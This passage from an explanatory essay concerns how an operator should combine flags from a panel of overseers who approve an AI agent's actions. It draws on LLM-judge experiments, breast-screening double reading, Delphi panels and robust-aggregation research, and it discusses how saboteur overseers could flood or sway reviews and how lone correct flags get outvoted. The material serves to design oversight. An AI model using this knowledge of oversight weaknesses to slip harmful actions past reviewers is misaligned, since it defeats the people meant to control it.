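Much of the improvement also came from how the two rules handled missing data. About 9.7% of the judgements were absent or unreadable. The majority rule accepted feedback only if eight judges called it valid, so each missing judgement worked like a vote against. The veto counted only votes of "invalid", so gaps hardly affected it. After the researchers repaired most of the gaps, the majority's maximum error fell to 4.8%, which is the fair figure to compare with the veto's 2.8%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a summary from the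 centre that ran the project, gives the 14.8% and the 2.8% but leaves out the 4.8%. On a harm panel, an absent overseer would likewise count as objecting if the rule required approvals, but as consenting if it counted flags.

The gain was more modest for individual items. The four-judge veto caught 30.9% of invalid feedback, against 19.2% for the majority, and still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback. It missed more than two-thirds of the invalid feedback, but its estimates of the valid share were close because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled. About 7.5% of all the feedback was invalid, so the veto wrongly accepted about 5.2% of the total and wrongly rejected about 4.2%, which left a net error of one percentage point. An operator who wants to stop harmful actions gets no benefit from that cancellation, and should judge the veto by the share of invalid feedback it catches.

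About 26% of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges, so even a one-judge veto could have caught no more than about three-quarters of it. If each judge had independently caught 20%, only 4.4% would have got past them all. The researchers also needed the experts' labels to find that four was the best number of flags, so anyone using a different panel would have to find the best number again.

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, tested the lowest possible threshold, a single flag. Three AI judges read a factual claim with evidence and chose among four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting evidence or not enough evidence. Under a majority vote, the panel recognised 77.3% of the 150 claims with conflicting evidence and gave the right verdict on 78% of 100 clear claims. When one judge's verdict of "conflicting" was enough to make it the panel's verdict, the panel recognised 89.3% of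 the conflicts but was right on only 67% of the clear claims.

The one-judge rule found 18 more conflicts and lost the correct verdicts on 11 clear claims in a sample for which Xu had deliberately collected conflicting claims. In the data set's ordinary development split, 38 of the 500 claims are conflicting and 427 are clear. At the same rates, the rule would find only about five more conflicts there and lose about 47 correct verdicts.

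Xu also examined 27 cases in which the panel had picked a side despite conflicting evidence. In 13, one judge declined to take a side and was outvoted two to one. In the other 14, all three judges made the same mistake. A lower threshold could have helped only in the first 13.

In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), panels of models searched for faulty steps in 200 solutions to competition mathematics problems. Two simple rules for combining their reports were the majority rule, which marked a step as faulty if more than half the models cited it, and the union rule, which marked a step if any model did. For a panel of five small and medium-sized models, the majority rule found 38.2% of the faulty steps and the union rule 78.5%. The published accuracy figures imply that the majority rule wrongly marked about 2% of the sound steps and the union rule about 20%.

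About 40% of the steps in these solutions were faulty, so 74% of the union's marks were correct. If only 1% of steps were faulty, about 4% of the union's marks and 15% of the majority's would be correct at the same error rates.

Part of the majority's weakness came from how Wang and colleagues counted agreement. Jurors had to cite the same step, so two who noticed the same mistake but pointed to neighbouring steps counted as disagreeing. Overseers who write free-text reports could split their votes in the same way if one objects to a deletion because of patient privacy and another because no backup exists. The operator should therefore count all the flags on an action together, even when the overseers give different reasons.

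Pooling helped even when the jurors were three copies of one model. Each copy alone found between 52% and 55% of the faulty steps. Counting a step as faulty if any copy flagged it raised this to 74%, with a small loss of precision. Identical jurors evidently miss some steps at random, so a low threshold catches steps that one copy misses and another flags.

### A pause instead of a veto

The obvious objection to *k* = 1 is that it gives every overseer a veto. A single malicious, anxious or stubborn person could stop all the agent's work, or only parts of it, such as a rival team's projects or the security updates that would lock an accomplice out. The saboteur in the table is easy to notice because she flags everything, while an honest overseer would flag two or three actions in a hundred. A selective saboteur could be harder to notice, because she may flag no more often than her colleagues.

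The objection is right if a flag cancels the action. It is much weaker if a flag only pauses the action until someone has looked into it, because a false alarm then delays the project instead of ending it. In the formula for *k*, this lowers *A*. If a missed harm is 50 times as bad as cancelling a harmless action, two flags are the right threshold for cancelling. If a pause is a fifth as bad as a cancellation, the ratio becomes 250 to 1 and a single flag should be enough to pause.

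That still holds if one of the nine overseers might be a saboteur who flags everything. At 250 to 1, the one-flag rule has the lower expected loss as long as the chance of this is below about 25%. Above that, the operator should require two flags even for a pause, or remove the saboteur.

An operator can also limit how often each overseer can pause an action alone. *k-ApprovalVeto* (Kizilkaya and Kempe, 2025) analyses a family of election rules that give every voter the same limited number of vetoes, each of which cancels one approval instead of eliminating a candidate. Those rules settle differences in preference, where no voter is mistaken, so their guarantees don't transfer to questions of fact. But a limit of, say, three lone pauses per overseer per week would cap how many actions a saboteur could stop alone. It would also prevent an honest overseer from stopping a fourth real harm in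 the same week, so flags that turn out to be correct shouldn't count against the limit.

A pause does little harm only if the action can wait, as the deletion of the clinic's database can. Lundteigen and Rausand give examples of safety devices that create danger when they activate needlessly, such as an airbag that goes off while someone is driving. An agent halfway through moving records between two systems may likewise do more damage by stopping than by finishing. For such tasks, the operator should collect the flags before the agent starts or define in advance the points at which it can stop safely.

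The operator must also decide what happens when a pause runs out. If the action then goes ahead automatically, a flag can only delay it, whether the flag came from a saboteur or from a truthful outlier warning of real harm. If the action is cancelled automatically, the pause amounts to a veto. The rule therefore works only if somebody examines the flag before the pause ends.

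## Sending a lone flag to review

The most direct way to use the time a pause provides is to require a second look at every lone flag. The flag delays the action until reviewers decide whether it should go ahead, even if no other overseer objected. On the clinic panel, the ninth overseer's 9 would hold up the deletion until two reviewers had asked her what she knew and looked at the clinic's systems themselves.

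Sending a lone flag to review can do better than any vote, but only if the reviewers look at something the panel didn't see. Two more people reading the agent's notes would probably agree with the first eight.

### Norwegian breast screening

The best evidence on such a rule comes from medicine. BreastScreen Norway invites women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently and score each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either scores a breast 2 ("probably benign") or higher, they discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests or dismiss the finding. If they can't agree, they consult a third radiologist.

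Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women for two years after screening. The programme found 3,024 cancers, and in 697 of these cases (23%) only one of the two readers had flagged the mammogram. A rule that required two flags would have missed all 697 at that screening.

The last column of the table counts cancers found before or at the next screening in women whom the radiologists had not recalled.

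| Readers who flagged | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Not recalled | Later cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 14,204 | 10,970 | 2,327 | 3,234 | 54 |
| One | 35,818 | 8,810 | 697 | 27,008 | 340 |
| Neither | 437,096 | 0 | 0 | 437,096 | 2,385 |

For each cancer found after a lone flag, the radiologists discussed about 51 women and recalled about 13. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) assume in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* that a review takes about five times as much reader time as a single reading. On that assumption, the 35,818 discussions added 18% to the work of reading every mammogram twice.

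The discussions also prevented many needless recalls. Recalling every woman either reader had flagged would have meant tests for 10.3% of the women screened, instead of 4.1%. The radiologists could also tell strong lone flags from weak ones. Of the women they recalled after a lone flag, 7.9% had cancer, while only 1.3% of those they dismissed were diagnosed in the next two years. They still recalled about twelve healthy women for every one with cancer, which is reasonable because a missed cancer is much worse than a needless test. Reviewers on a harm panel should likewise treat a missed harm as much worse than a false alarm.

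The figure of 697 somewhat overstates the benefit, because the cancers that only one reader flagged were less advanced on average. The invasive ones had a median diameter of 11 mm, compared with 14 mm when both readers had flagged the case, and fewer had reached the lymph nodes (16% against 24%). A quarter of the single-reader cancers were still confined to the milk ducts, and some of these might never have harmed the patient. The other three-quarters were invasive. *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024) reports the same proportion among 132 single-reader cancers from Swindon.

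### Cancers that the reviewers dismissed

In the two years after screening, 911 women developed interval cancers, which are found between screenings. The radiologists had discussed and dismissed 117 of these women, 97 of them after a lone flag. After adjusting for age and for whether it was a woman's first screening, Martiniussen and colleagues found that dismissed women had 2.4 times the odds of an interval cancer of women whom both readers had cleared. The rates were 3.9 per 1,000 among dismissed women and 1.7 per 1,000 among those cleared by both readers.

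These tumours were more dangerous than the ones found through lone flags. The invasive cancers had a median diameter of 20 mm, and 42% had reached the lymph nodes.

Including cancers found at the next screening, 340 women developed cancer after the radiologists had dismissed a lone flag. If all 340 flags were correct, the radiologists acted on only about two-thirds of the correct lone flags (697 of 1,037). That estimate is probably too low, since some of the later cancers were new or in the other breast. In an earlier Norwegian study of women who had been recalled and then cleared, only 43% of the interval cancers matched the finding that had prompted the recall. If the same proportion applied here, the radiologists acted on 83% of the correct flags.

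Recalling all 27,008 dismissed women would have found at most one cancer for every 79 recalls. Martiniussen and colleagues suggest offering these women another mammogram after one year instead of two, as a cheaper precaution. An operator could take similar care after dismissing a flag. If the reviewers of the database deletion found no patient records, the agent could take the database offline but keep a copy for a month, in case the reviewers had looked in the wrong place.

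Reviews can't help when nobody raises a flag. Both readers had cleared 735 of the 911 women who developed interval cancers.

### Two British audits

Lone flags account for a much smaller share of the cancers in some British programmes. In Coventry, Solihull and Warwickshire, a third reader settles disagreements. Garnett (2011), in *Arbitration cancers*, counted 5,635 disagreements over two screening rounds. Doctors then examined 1,519 of the women and found 128 cancers, 3.6% of the 3,516 cancers in the audit. At King's College Hospital in London, Batohi, Rahim and colleagues (2013), in *Audit of screening-detected breast cancers with discordant interpretations on double-read screening mammography*, found that only one reader had flagged 57 of 670 cancers, or 8.5%.

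The yield per review was much more stable. About 2.3% of the reviews in Garnett's audit led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 1.9% in Norway. The main difference was how many cases went to review. For every cancer found by screening, Norway had about twelve lone flags and the Coventry service had 1.6. Norwegian readers send even "probably benign" findings to discussion, which may explain much of this. An operator can't take the 23% figure as a forecast, because the share of harms that a review rule catches depends heavily on how readily overseers flag.

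### Who reviews, and what they know

Overseers should submit their first reports without seeing anyone else's. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021) studied readings of mammograms from 1.1 million women in England. Some second readers could see the first reader's decision and others could not. When the first reader had recalled a woman attending her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. When the first reader had not recalled her, seeing the decision made no difference.

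Copying a lone flag turns it into a joint one, and centres that review only disagreements then recall the case without discussion. Cooper and colleagues found no clear effect on the number of cancers detected. Part of the gap in recalls may have other causes, because centres differed in their habits. On a harm panel, an honest colleague might copy a liar's flag, and the two flags together would stop an action that a reviewer would have cleared.

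Practice varies on who reviews a flag. Thirteen of the English centres used a third reader, and 33 used a group of two or more. In Norway the person who raised the flag takes part in the discussion. She can then point out what her colleague overlooked, but she can also persuade a colleague with an invented story, or give way to a senior one. In one compromise, she explains the flag and answers questions, but people who did not submit a report make the decision. On the clinic panel, at least one of those people would need access to the clinic's systems.

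Reviewers who don't know the reason for a flag may dismiss a correct one. Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with an AI model for 45,602 British women and had pairs of experienced readers review the cases that needed it. The model marked suspicious areas on the image but didn't explain them. The reviewers rightly overruled it on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had flagged. They also overruled 93 correct flags, mostly for cancers that surfaced years later. In 48 of the 84 cases where the tumours' locations were known, the model had marked at least one tumour in the right place. The first reader or the model had flagged 32% of the interval cancers before review, but only 9% would have led to a recall afterwards.

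Reviewers may also judge a flag by who raised it. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* describes a Swedish trial with nearly 55,000 women in which an AI model read every mammogram alongside two radiologists. After discussion, radiologists recalled 14.2% of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of those whom only the model had flagged. Cancer was found in 3.4% of the women recalled after a lone radiologist's flag and 22% of those recalled after the model's. Per 1,000 flags, about five cancers were found when a lone radiologist had raised the flag and ten when the model had, although reviewers recalled women flagged by the model about a third as often. The researchers caution that the model may have flagged signs that are harder for a radiologist to see, so distrust may not explain the lower recall rate.

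An operator could hide the flagger's name to prevent this kind of bias, but should still tell the reviewers what the flagger checked. For example, the note "An overseer with access to the clinic's systems reports patient records in this database" gives reviewers something to verify without revealing whether the overseer is senior, popular or often in the minority.

### From two readers to nine overseers

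Panels in Norway have two members, so only one person has stayed silent when there is a lone flag. With a panel of nine, eight people have stayed silent, and if they could have seen the harm, reviewers should expect to find fewer harms per lone flag.

Trials with more readers give some idea of how the workload grows. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, added an AI model to the usual two radiologists for 15,356 German women. The number of reviews rose from 1,403 to 2,264, recalls from 689 to 838, and cancers found from 105 to 115. Reviews of the two radiologists' flags found one cancer per 13 reviews, while reviews of the model's additional flags found one per 86. The extra cancers were also less aggressive.

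*Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis* (Skaane, Østerås and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which four radiologists in Oslo independently read the images of each of 24,301 women. For 15.6% of the women, at least one of the four flagged the images. Three-quarters of these cases were dismissed after discussion, and the rest included 230 women with cancer. In 130 of those 230, at least one reader had missed the cancer.

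Two of the four Oslo readers saw only ordinary mammograms, while the other two also had tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional picture of the breast. The readers with tomosynthesis found 55 cancers that the other two missed. Radiologists who looked at the ordinary images again years later still could not see nine of those cancers, so rereading the ordinary mammograms would not have confirmed those nine flags.

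Most of the other misses were oversights. Of the 71 cancers that one tomosynthesis reader flagged and the other missed, radiologists later judged that 69 had been visible enough to act on. Those radiologists knew the outcome by the end of their review, and knowing it makes a tumour easier to see. Still, screening mostly tests whether a second look corrects oversights when all the readers have the same images. The clinic panel's problem is closer to the nine invisible cancers, and its outcome depends on whether the reviewers can see the ninth overseer's evidence.

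### Asking outliers for their reasons

The panel itself can also review the flag. In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method for collecting expert opinion without a meeting. In its classic form, as *Making better decisions in groups* describes it, each member privately writes down an opinion and the reasons for it. A moderator circulates an anonymous summary, the members may revise their opinions, and the process repeats until they agree or reach a limit set in advance.

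Some moderators circulate only the comments of members whose ratings were unusually high or low, according to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*. On the clinic panel, the eight colleagues would then read that a clinic still keeps patient records in the database. They could check this and score the deletion again. In the hidden-profile experiments, facts that only one member knew often failed to influence the group. Here the moderator shows everyone such a fact, so the member who knew it doesn't have to win an argument.

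Circulating the panel's scores along with the reasons may work against this. In three Delphi surveys on what clinical trials should measure, participants gave 2,298 reasons for changing a score. *Vicarious thinking is a key driver of score change* (2020) classifies 424 of these as thinking from someone else's point of view, and participants attributed 291 of the 424 to seeing other people's scores. Seeing a score can therefore change minds, although the score contains no evidence about the question. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright conclude from a review of social psychology that pressure towards consensus persists even when panel members are anonymous, and that members may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of status when it is a poor guide to expertise.

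A change of mind is not necessarily an improvement. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) tested how people revise forecasts after seeing other people's opinions. Group size affected how often they changed their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them. *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* (2026), a small pilot experiment with mock jurors, used open discussion instead of a Delphi procedure. A planted dissenter failed to persuade the others, and all six participants who had initially voted "not guilty" changed to "guilty". They may have been swayed by the majority or have reconsidered the evidence.

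Dissenters may also drop out between rounds. *The COMET Handbook*, a guide to choosing outcomes for clinical trials, gives examples in which between 0% and 17% of participants did so. One overseer leaving a panel of nine is an 11% loss, within that range, but if she is the only dissenter, the remaining eight are unanimous. Researchers have often suspected that people with minority views are more likely to leave, but *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (2025) describes the reasons for dropping out as unclear and under-researched. An operator can check by comparing the first-round scores of those who left and those who stayed, as the protocol *Development of a checklist of standard items for processing individual participant data* proposes.

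The evidence doesn't show how often a correct outlier persuades a Delphi panel. Until somebody measures that, it seems safer to circulate the outlier's reason without the panel's average. It also seems safer to keep a first-round flag open until someone has answered the reason, even if the overseer who raised the flag later lowers her score or leaves.

### When someone floods the reviewers

Reviewing every lone flag lets a saboteur waste the reviewers' time. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, and two compromised overseers flag all of them. If each flag gets its own review, that makes 2,000 reviews. If a review takes as much work as five readings, the total is equivalent to 10,000 readings, more than the 9,000 that the whole panel of nine needed to judge the actions. Reviewing both flags on an action together halves the number of reviews, but every action still needs one.

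Honest flaggers can also send a very large number of cases to review. When Warren and colleagues replaced the second reader with the AI model, the number of reviews at one of their two centres rose from 891 to 2,158.

The obvious defence is a quota. If each overseer can send at most 20 actions to review, the two saboteurs can create at most 40 reviews instead of 2,000. They can still delay 40 actions of their choice, but the reviewers have time to look at each one properly.

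A quota of 20 flags is tight even for an ordinary honest overseer. If ten of 1,000 actions are harmful, an overseer who flags 30% of harmful actions and 2% of harmless ones will raise about 23 flags. About 20 of these will be false alarms, which count against the quota just as real warnings do.

The quota leaves many more harms unreviewed when a truthful overseer sees many of them. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 actions would damage systems that only the ninth overseer can see. Even if she never raises a false alarm, she can send only 20 to review, and the other 30 go ahead unless a colleague happens to flag them. If she also flags 2% of the harmless actions, she has 69 flags to raise. If these are spread evenly through the 1,000 actions, her quota runs out after about 14 real harms, leaving 36 unreviewed. She could save her flags for the worst cases, but she doesn't know what the agent will propose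 next.

The exemption for correct flags, suggested earlier for lone pauses, helps her without helping the saboteurs. Each saboteur still runs out after 20 rejections, whereas she would have only 19 in total if the reviewers made no mistakes. But if they wrongly dismissed a third of her real warnings, roughly the worst case in the Norwegian figures, she would reach 20 rejections after about 39 flags, with 22 harms still to come. The exemption is therefore more reliable if the review ends with a check of the facts than with another opinion.

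The operator can also count the reasons for flags instead of the flagged actions. Many of the ninth overseer's 50 flags may have the same cause, such as a clinic that still uses a group of databases marked as unused. One review could confirm this, and the operator could then hold every affected action. A saboteur could give one reason for 1,000 flags, but one review would then be enough to reject them all.

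When the flags beyond an overseer's quota have different reasons, the operator can review a random sample of them. A sample of ten from the ninth overseer would include about seven real harms. Ten from a saboteur who flags everything would usually include one or none, because only 5% of the actions are harmful. If the reviewers can recognise the harms, even a small sample would show the operator whose quota to raise.

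## Checking a few claims against the facts

When reviewers check the clinic's database, they find out whether one flag is correct. An operator can also use a small amount of checking to decide which of several conflicting accounts to believe, even if most of the reports are wrong.

### Keeping two answers until a check

The median returns a single answer and needs more than half of the reports to be good. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what is possible when only a share α of the data is good and α may be far below one half. When α is one half or less, no method can reliably pick the right answer, but a method can still return a short list that contains it.

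A problem is list-decodable if an efficient algorithm can return at most *m* answers, at least one of which is within ε of the truth. If a share α of the data is good, the list usually needs about 1/α entries, because the data can contain at most 1/α separate groups of that size.

Semi-verified learning uses a few carefully checked data points to choose from the list of candidates. Charikar and colleagues estimate that choosing among *m* candidates takes on the order of log *m* verified points, so doubling the list adds only a few checks. In some problems a single verified point is enough.

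The clinic panel has two candidate judgements, "harmless" and "harmful". Taking the median discards "harmful" before anyone has looked at the database. A semi-verified rule would keep both and have someone check a fact on which they differ, such as whether the clinic still uses the records.

Even an imperfect check can make the flagger's honesty matter much less. Suppose an inspector finds patient records 95% of the time when they exist and wrongly reports them 1% of the time when they don't. In the earlier example, a lone flag from an honest overseer whose colleagues could not have seen the harm gave a 29% chance of harm. That rises to 97% if the inspector finds records and falls to 2.0% if not. If there is a 10% chance that the flagger is compromised, the chance of harm starts at 6.6%, then rises to 87% if the inspector finds records and falls to 0.35% if not.

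If a missed harm is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, even the 2.0% is above the 1% cut-off for a pause. A second, independent inspection that also found nothing would reduce the 2.0% to 0.1%.

Longer lists can contain more accurate answers. Chen, Compton and colleagues (2025), in *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation*, studied data points with many coordinates, where the good points follow a bell curve with a spread of 1 in every direction. Earlier methods returned about 1/α candidates for the centre, and the best of them could still be off by around √log(1/α). The new result guarantees a candidate within any chosen distance ε, from a list of size

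L = exp(O(log²(1/α) / ε²))

where O hides a constant factor. No method can manage with a much shorter list. Choosing from it takes on the order of log *L*/ε² trusted points. If the hidden constants were 1, then α = 1/9 and ε = 0.5 would give a list of about 240 million candidates, but only about 77 trusted points would be needed to choose one. This helps when an answer has many components. For a single score from 0 to 10, a list of the eleven possible scores already contains the right one, and all the difficulty lies in the check.

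### A manager who rates a few items

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied the idea to crowds of human raters. In the simplest version, *n* workers rate *n* items whose quality lies between 0 and 1. At least α*n* workers are reliable, but the manager doesn't know which. The others may collude and may know how the reliable ones behave. The manager wants to find the best share β of the items. The method has five steps:

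1. Each worker rates a limited number of randomly chosen items.
2. The manager puts the ratings in a table with a row for each worker and a column for each item. Most cells are empty, and two workers have rarely rated the same item, so comparing workers in pairs is useless.
3. An algorithm fills in a second table that marks the best share β of items for each worker. It follows the ratings as closely as it can while keeping the table simple, meaning that many rows repeat the same few patterns. Reliable workers roughly agree, so their rows come out alike.
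4. The manager personally rates a few random items, after the workers have finished.
5. The algorithm finds the α*n* rows that best match the manager's ratings, averages them and turns the average into a final selection.

The third step also gives every worker the same number of "best" marks to distribute. Otherwise, a spammer who gave top ratings to a random half of the items would outweigh honest workers who gave them to only a tenth.

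The method succeeds with at least 99% probability if

ratings per worker ≥ Ω(1 / (βα³ε⁴))

ratings by the manager ≥ Ω(log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²))

Success means that the average quality of the selected items is at most ε below that of the truly best ones, and Ω again omits a constant factor. Neither bound contains *n*, so each person has no more work in a crowd of a million than in a crowd of ten thousand. Halving the reliable share α multiplies the ratings needed from each worker by eight but barely increases the number needed from the manager. Halving the permitted error ε multiplies each worker's ratings by 16 and the manager's by slightly more than four.

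When α is below one half, the manager's own ratings are necessary, because dishonest workers could behave just like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled. This creates the same problem as the two worlds with identical reports.

However, the method defines quality as the manager's own rating, averaged over any random error, so it finds the workers who agree with the manager, whether or not the manager is right. A manager who judged database deletions by reading the agent's notes would agree with the other eight overseers against the ninth, and the method would select their answers. The manager has to base the few ratings on the clinic's systems, because otherwise they only add support for the majority.

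### How small the reliable share can be

Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, found the smallest share of good reviewers that can still be useful when the crowd is enormous. There are *n* yes-or-no items, and each reviewer judges *r* of them, chosen at random. A share α of the reviewers are good, and each of their answers is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others. The learner also knows the true answers to a few random items. Recovery of nearly all the answers is possible if

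α > 1 / (2 − 2p)ʳ

If every reviewer judges ten items and the good ones never err, α only has to exceed 1/1024.

The figure comes from the 1,024 possible answer patterns for ten yes-or-no items. If more than 1/1024 of the reviewers are good, more than 1/1024 of the people who judged any given ten items submitted the true pattern. The shares of all 1,024 patterns add up to 1, so at least one pattern has a share below 1/1024, and the learner can rule it out. Repeating this for every group of ten items leaves only a few substantially different sets of answers, and the learner uses the verified items to find the right one. If good reviewers make errors at rate *p*, only a share (1 − *p*)ʳ of them get all *r* items right, which gives the general formula. An error rate of 10% raises the threshold from 1/1024 to about 1/357.

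At or below the threshold, the bad reviewers can make every pattern equally common, and the reports then contain no information at all.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, used checks to remove bad workers. They wanted to learn a rule that classifies new cases correctly, even when most of the workers supplying the answers may be adversaries. Suppose 20% of the workers are reliable and never err. A wrong answer can then get at most 80% of the votes, so any answer with more than that must be right. If no answer gets more than 80%, at least 20% of the workers must be wrong, whichever answer is true. Asking a trusted expert about that case shows who they are, and removing them raises the share of reliable workers.

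Colluding workers must therefore either answer correctly or be caught. The number of questions the expert must answer depends on the share of workers who are reliable, but does not grow with the amount of data. Reliable workers may make some errors, but the proof requires their error rate to be below α/16, which is 1.25% in this example.

If the operator of the clinic panel assumes only that one overseer in nine is reliable, an eight-to-one majority is not large enough to trust. The operator then has to check every lone flag and can accept only a unanimous verdict without checking. But removing everyone who failed the check would be a mistake, because the eight had no way of seeing the harm they missed, and the ninth may know nothing about the agent's next action.

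### Why these results don't fit a panel of nine

The bounds for large crowds are little use for a small panel. With α = 1/9, half the actions to be approved and a permitted error of 0.1, the formula from Steinhardt and colleagues gives about 15 million ratings per overseer, if the hidden constant is 1. Meister and Valiant's method needs roughly *n*ʳ reviewers for *n* actions, so that many people judge each possible group of items. With one good reviewer in nine, *r* must be at least 4, so 1,000 actions would need about a trillion reviewers.

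The guarantees also permit a small share of errors, which could include every rare harm. If Steinhardt and colleagues' method approved 500 actions with ε = 0.01, five that should have been harmless could be as harmful as the scale allows. Meister and Valiant give an example even closer to the panel's problem. Suppose the reports establish that at most one of *n* answers is "false", but not which one. The learner can then get nearly every answer right by assuming that all are "true", but finding the exception takes a number of checks proportional to *n*.

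On the clinic panel, the ninth overseer's flag provides that hint. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions would cause harm that only she can recognise. An operator who checked actions at random would need nearly 60 checks for a 95% chance of including one of the 50. If the overseer raised no false alarms, the operator would find one by checking the first action on which she and her colleagues disagreed. Disagreements can therefore help choose what to check even when a panel is too small to rely on the statistics of crowds.

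### Testing reports on a trusted sample

Machine learning researchers have built the same principle into rules for combining updates. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, have the server try each worker's update on a small sample of its own data. An update *u* gets the score

f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

Here *f* is the model's error on the sample, *x* is the current model and γ is the step size. The first two terms measure how much the update reduces the error, and the last, weighted by ρ, penalizes large changes. The server discards the *b* updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

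The proof requires only that at least one worker is good and that *b* is at least the number of faulty workers. With nine workers, the server could allow for eight faulty ones by keeping only the best update, while Krum can allow for at most three. In their experiments with 20 workers, Xie and colleagues checked updates on samples of only four images, while each worker computed its update from 100.

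*On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) measures how much untrusted updates add to a trusted sample. A classifier trained only on 1,500 trusted images reached 60.9% accuracy. Accuracy reached 91.3% when the server used a trusted set of the same size to help combine updates from many participants, 60% of whom had trained on falsified labels. So even a mostly dishonest group can supply useful information if the server has a way to test it.

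Trusted samples are sometimes hard to get. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, calls Zeno's reliance on them impractical in some circumstances. According to *SAGE* (2026), one defence against falsified training data assumes that 20% of the data has been verified, or 10,000 images for a common benchmark. *SAGE* needs far fewer because it uses verified examples of both false and good data. An operator could likewise record flags that turned out to be false as well as confirmed harms.

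The test sample has to cover the kind of harm in question, as do the checked answers that some users of Dawid–Skene start from. *Bant* (2025), a method similar to Zeno, draws its test sample from the server's own data when participants hold different data. If nothing in that sample resembles what an honest outlier has seen, her update may score badly even if it lowers the error where it matters.

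Operators should wait until the reports are in before choosing what to check. A saboteur who knew beforehand which flags the operator would check could tell the truth about those and lie about the others. Zeno's server draws its sample only after the updates arrive, and the manager in the crowdsourcing method rates items last.

### When one honest participant is enough

A majority vote on a panel of nine needs at least five honest members. Some protocols need only one honest participant, because they let that person prove the others wrong.

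The best-developed case is in computing, where a client with a weak computer pays several servers to run a long program and doesn't trust any of them. In *Two 1-Round Protocols for Delegation of Computation*, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011) describe an approach they call refereed delegation, in which the client gets the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013) extends this to any program that a computer can run efficiently.

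Suppose two servers run a program of about a million steps and report different results. Both started from the same state, so they must have diverged at some first step. The client asks each for a fingerprint of its state halfway through. A fingerprint is a short code computed from all the data, and a server can't later produce different data with the same code. If the two fingerprints match, the servers diverged in the second half, and if not, in the first. Each question halves the search, so after about 20 questions the client finds a single step that both servers began in the same state and finished in different ones. The client runs that step and rejects any server that got it wrong. An honest server is never rejected, so with nine servers the client needs at most eight disputes to find the right answer.

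*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapted this to the training and running of neural networks. Its referee first finds the training step at which two servers diverged and then the single operation within it. Checking that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. In total, the method takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once, whereas a cryptographic proof from a single server takes at least 10,000 times as much.

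Honest servers must get identical results, down to the last digit. Different chips add numbers in different orders and round them differently, so one of two honest servers could appear dishonest. Arun and colleagues wrote software that keeps the order the same, which slowed a small language model by around 60%. If every server is dishonest, the referee still eliminates all but one and accepts that server's wrong result.

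These protocols check programs whose every step is known, while a harm panel makes claims about the world. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) comes closer to the panel's situation. A researcher has to choose between two models that predict how proteins interact, and testing one prediction means making the proteins and imaging them. Two advisers know more than the researcher, but only one is honest. In the simplest version, the researcher asks both for the true results on a sample of cases. If they disagree, the researcher runs the experiment for one disputed case and accepts the rest of the results from the adviser who was right.

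One experiment is enough because the researcher assumes that the other adviser is honest throughout. Overseers who are merely mistaken don't fit that assumption, since someone who is right about one database can be wrong about the next. The paper also proves that the learner needs access to the truth. A dishonest adviser can always claim that reality matches the worse model, and the learner can't refute this without seeing a case where the two differ.

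The ninth overseer on the clinic panel could name one patient whose treatment depends on a record in the database, and the operator could then ask the clinic about that patient. If the database were unused, a saboteur would have no such patient to name. The other eight overseers would have to search the whole database to prove that it contains nothing important, but they don't need to, because anyone who disagrees can point to an exception. The operator could let the deletion go ahead unless someone names a record that turns out to be in use.

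That rule is safe only if somebody who knows of such a record speaks up. In refereed delegation, an honest server is one that has run the program. The eight colleagues were honest too, but they had only read the notes. If the ninth overseer took a bribe to stay silent, nobody else on the panel could expose her.

### Harms that nobody can check in time

Some harms appear too slowly to confirm during a two-day pause. If an agent changes how a clinic schedules follow-up appointments, the damage to patients may take months to show. An overseer who predicts this damage may be right, but the operator can check only the facts behind the prediction, such as how many appointments the new schedule would delay, and must still judge how the delays will affect patients.

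People disagree about other harms even when they all have the same facts. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that test questions with known answers make no sense for open-ended tasks, where several answers may be equally good. Their method uses the manager's judgement instead. This is reasonable if the manager is entitled to set the standard, but using the manager's judgement settles a disagreement about values by authority and doesn't show which side was right.

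Irreversible actions are the hardest to test. Zeno's server can try an update, measure the result and discard it. The operator could similarly take the clinic's database offline for a while as a trial, but sending a confidential file to a stranger can't be undone. The operator can look up the recipient beforehand, but can't find out what they will do with the file.

Saboteurs could exploit this by making only claims that nobody can check. An operator who responded by ignoring all uncheckable flags would also ignore truthful warnings about slow and irreversible harms. A flag that nobody has been able to check should keep its original weight, unlike one that failed a check.

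## Weighting overseers by their record or by their predictions of the others

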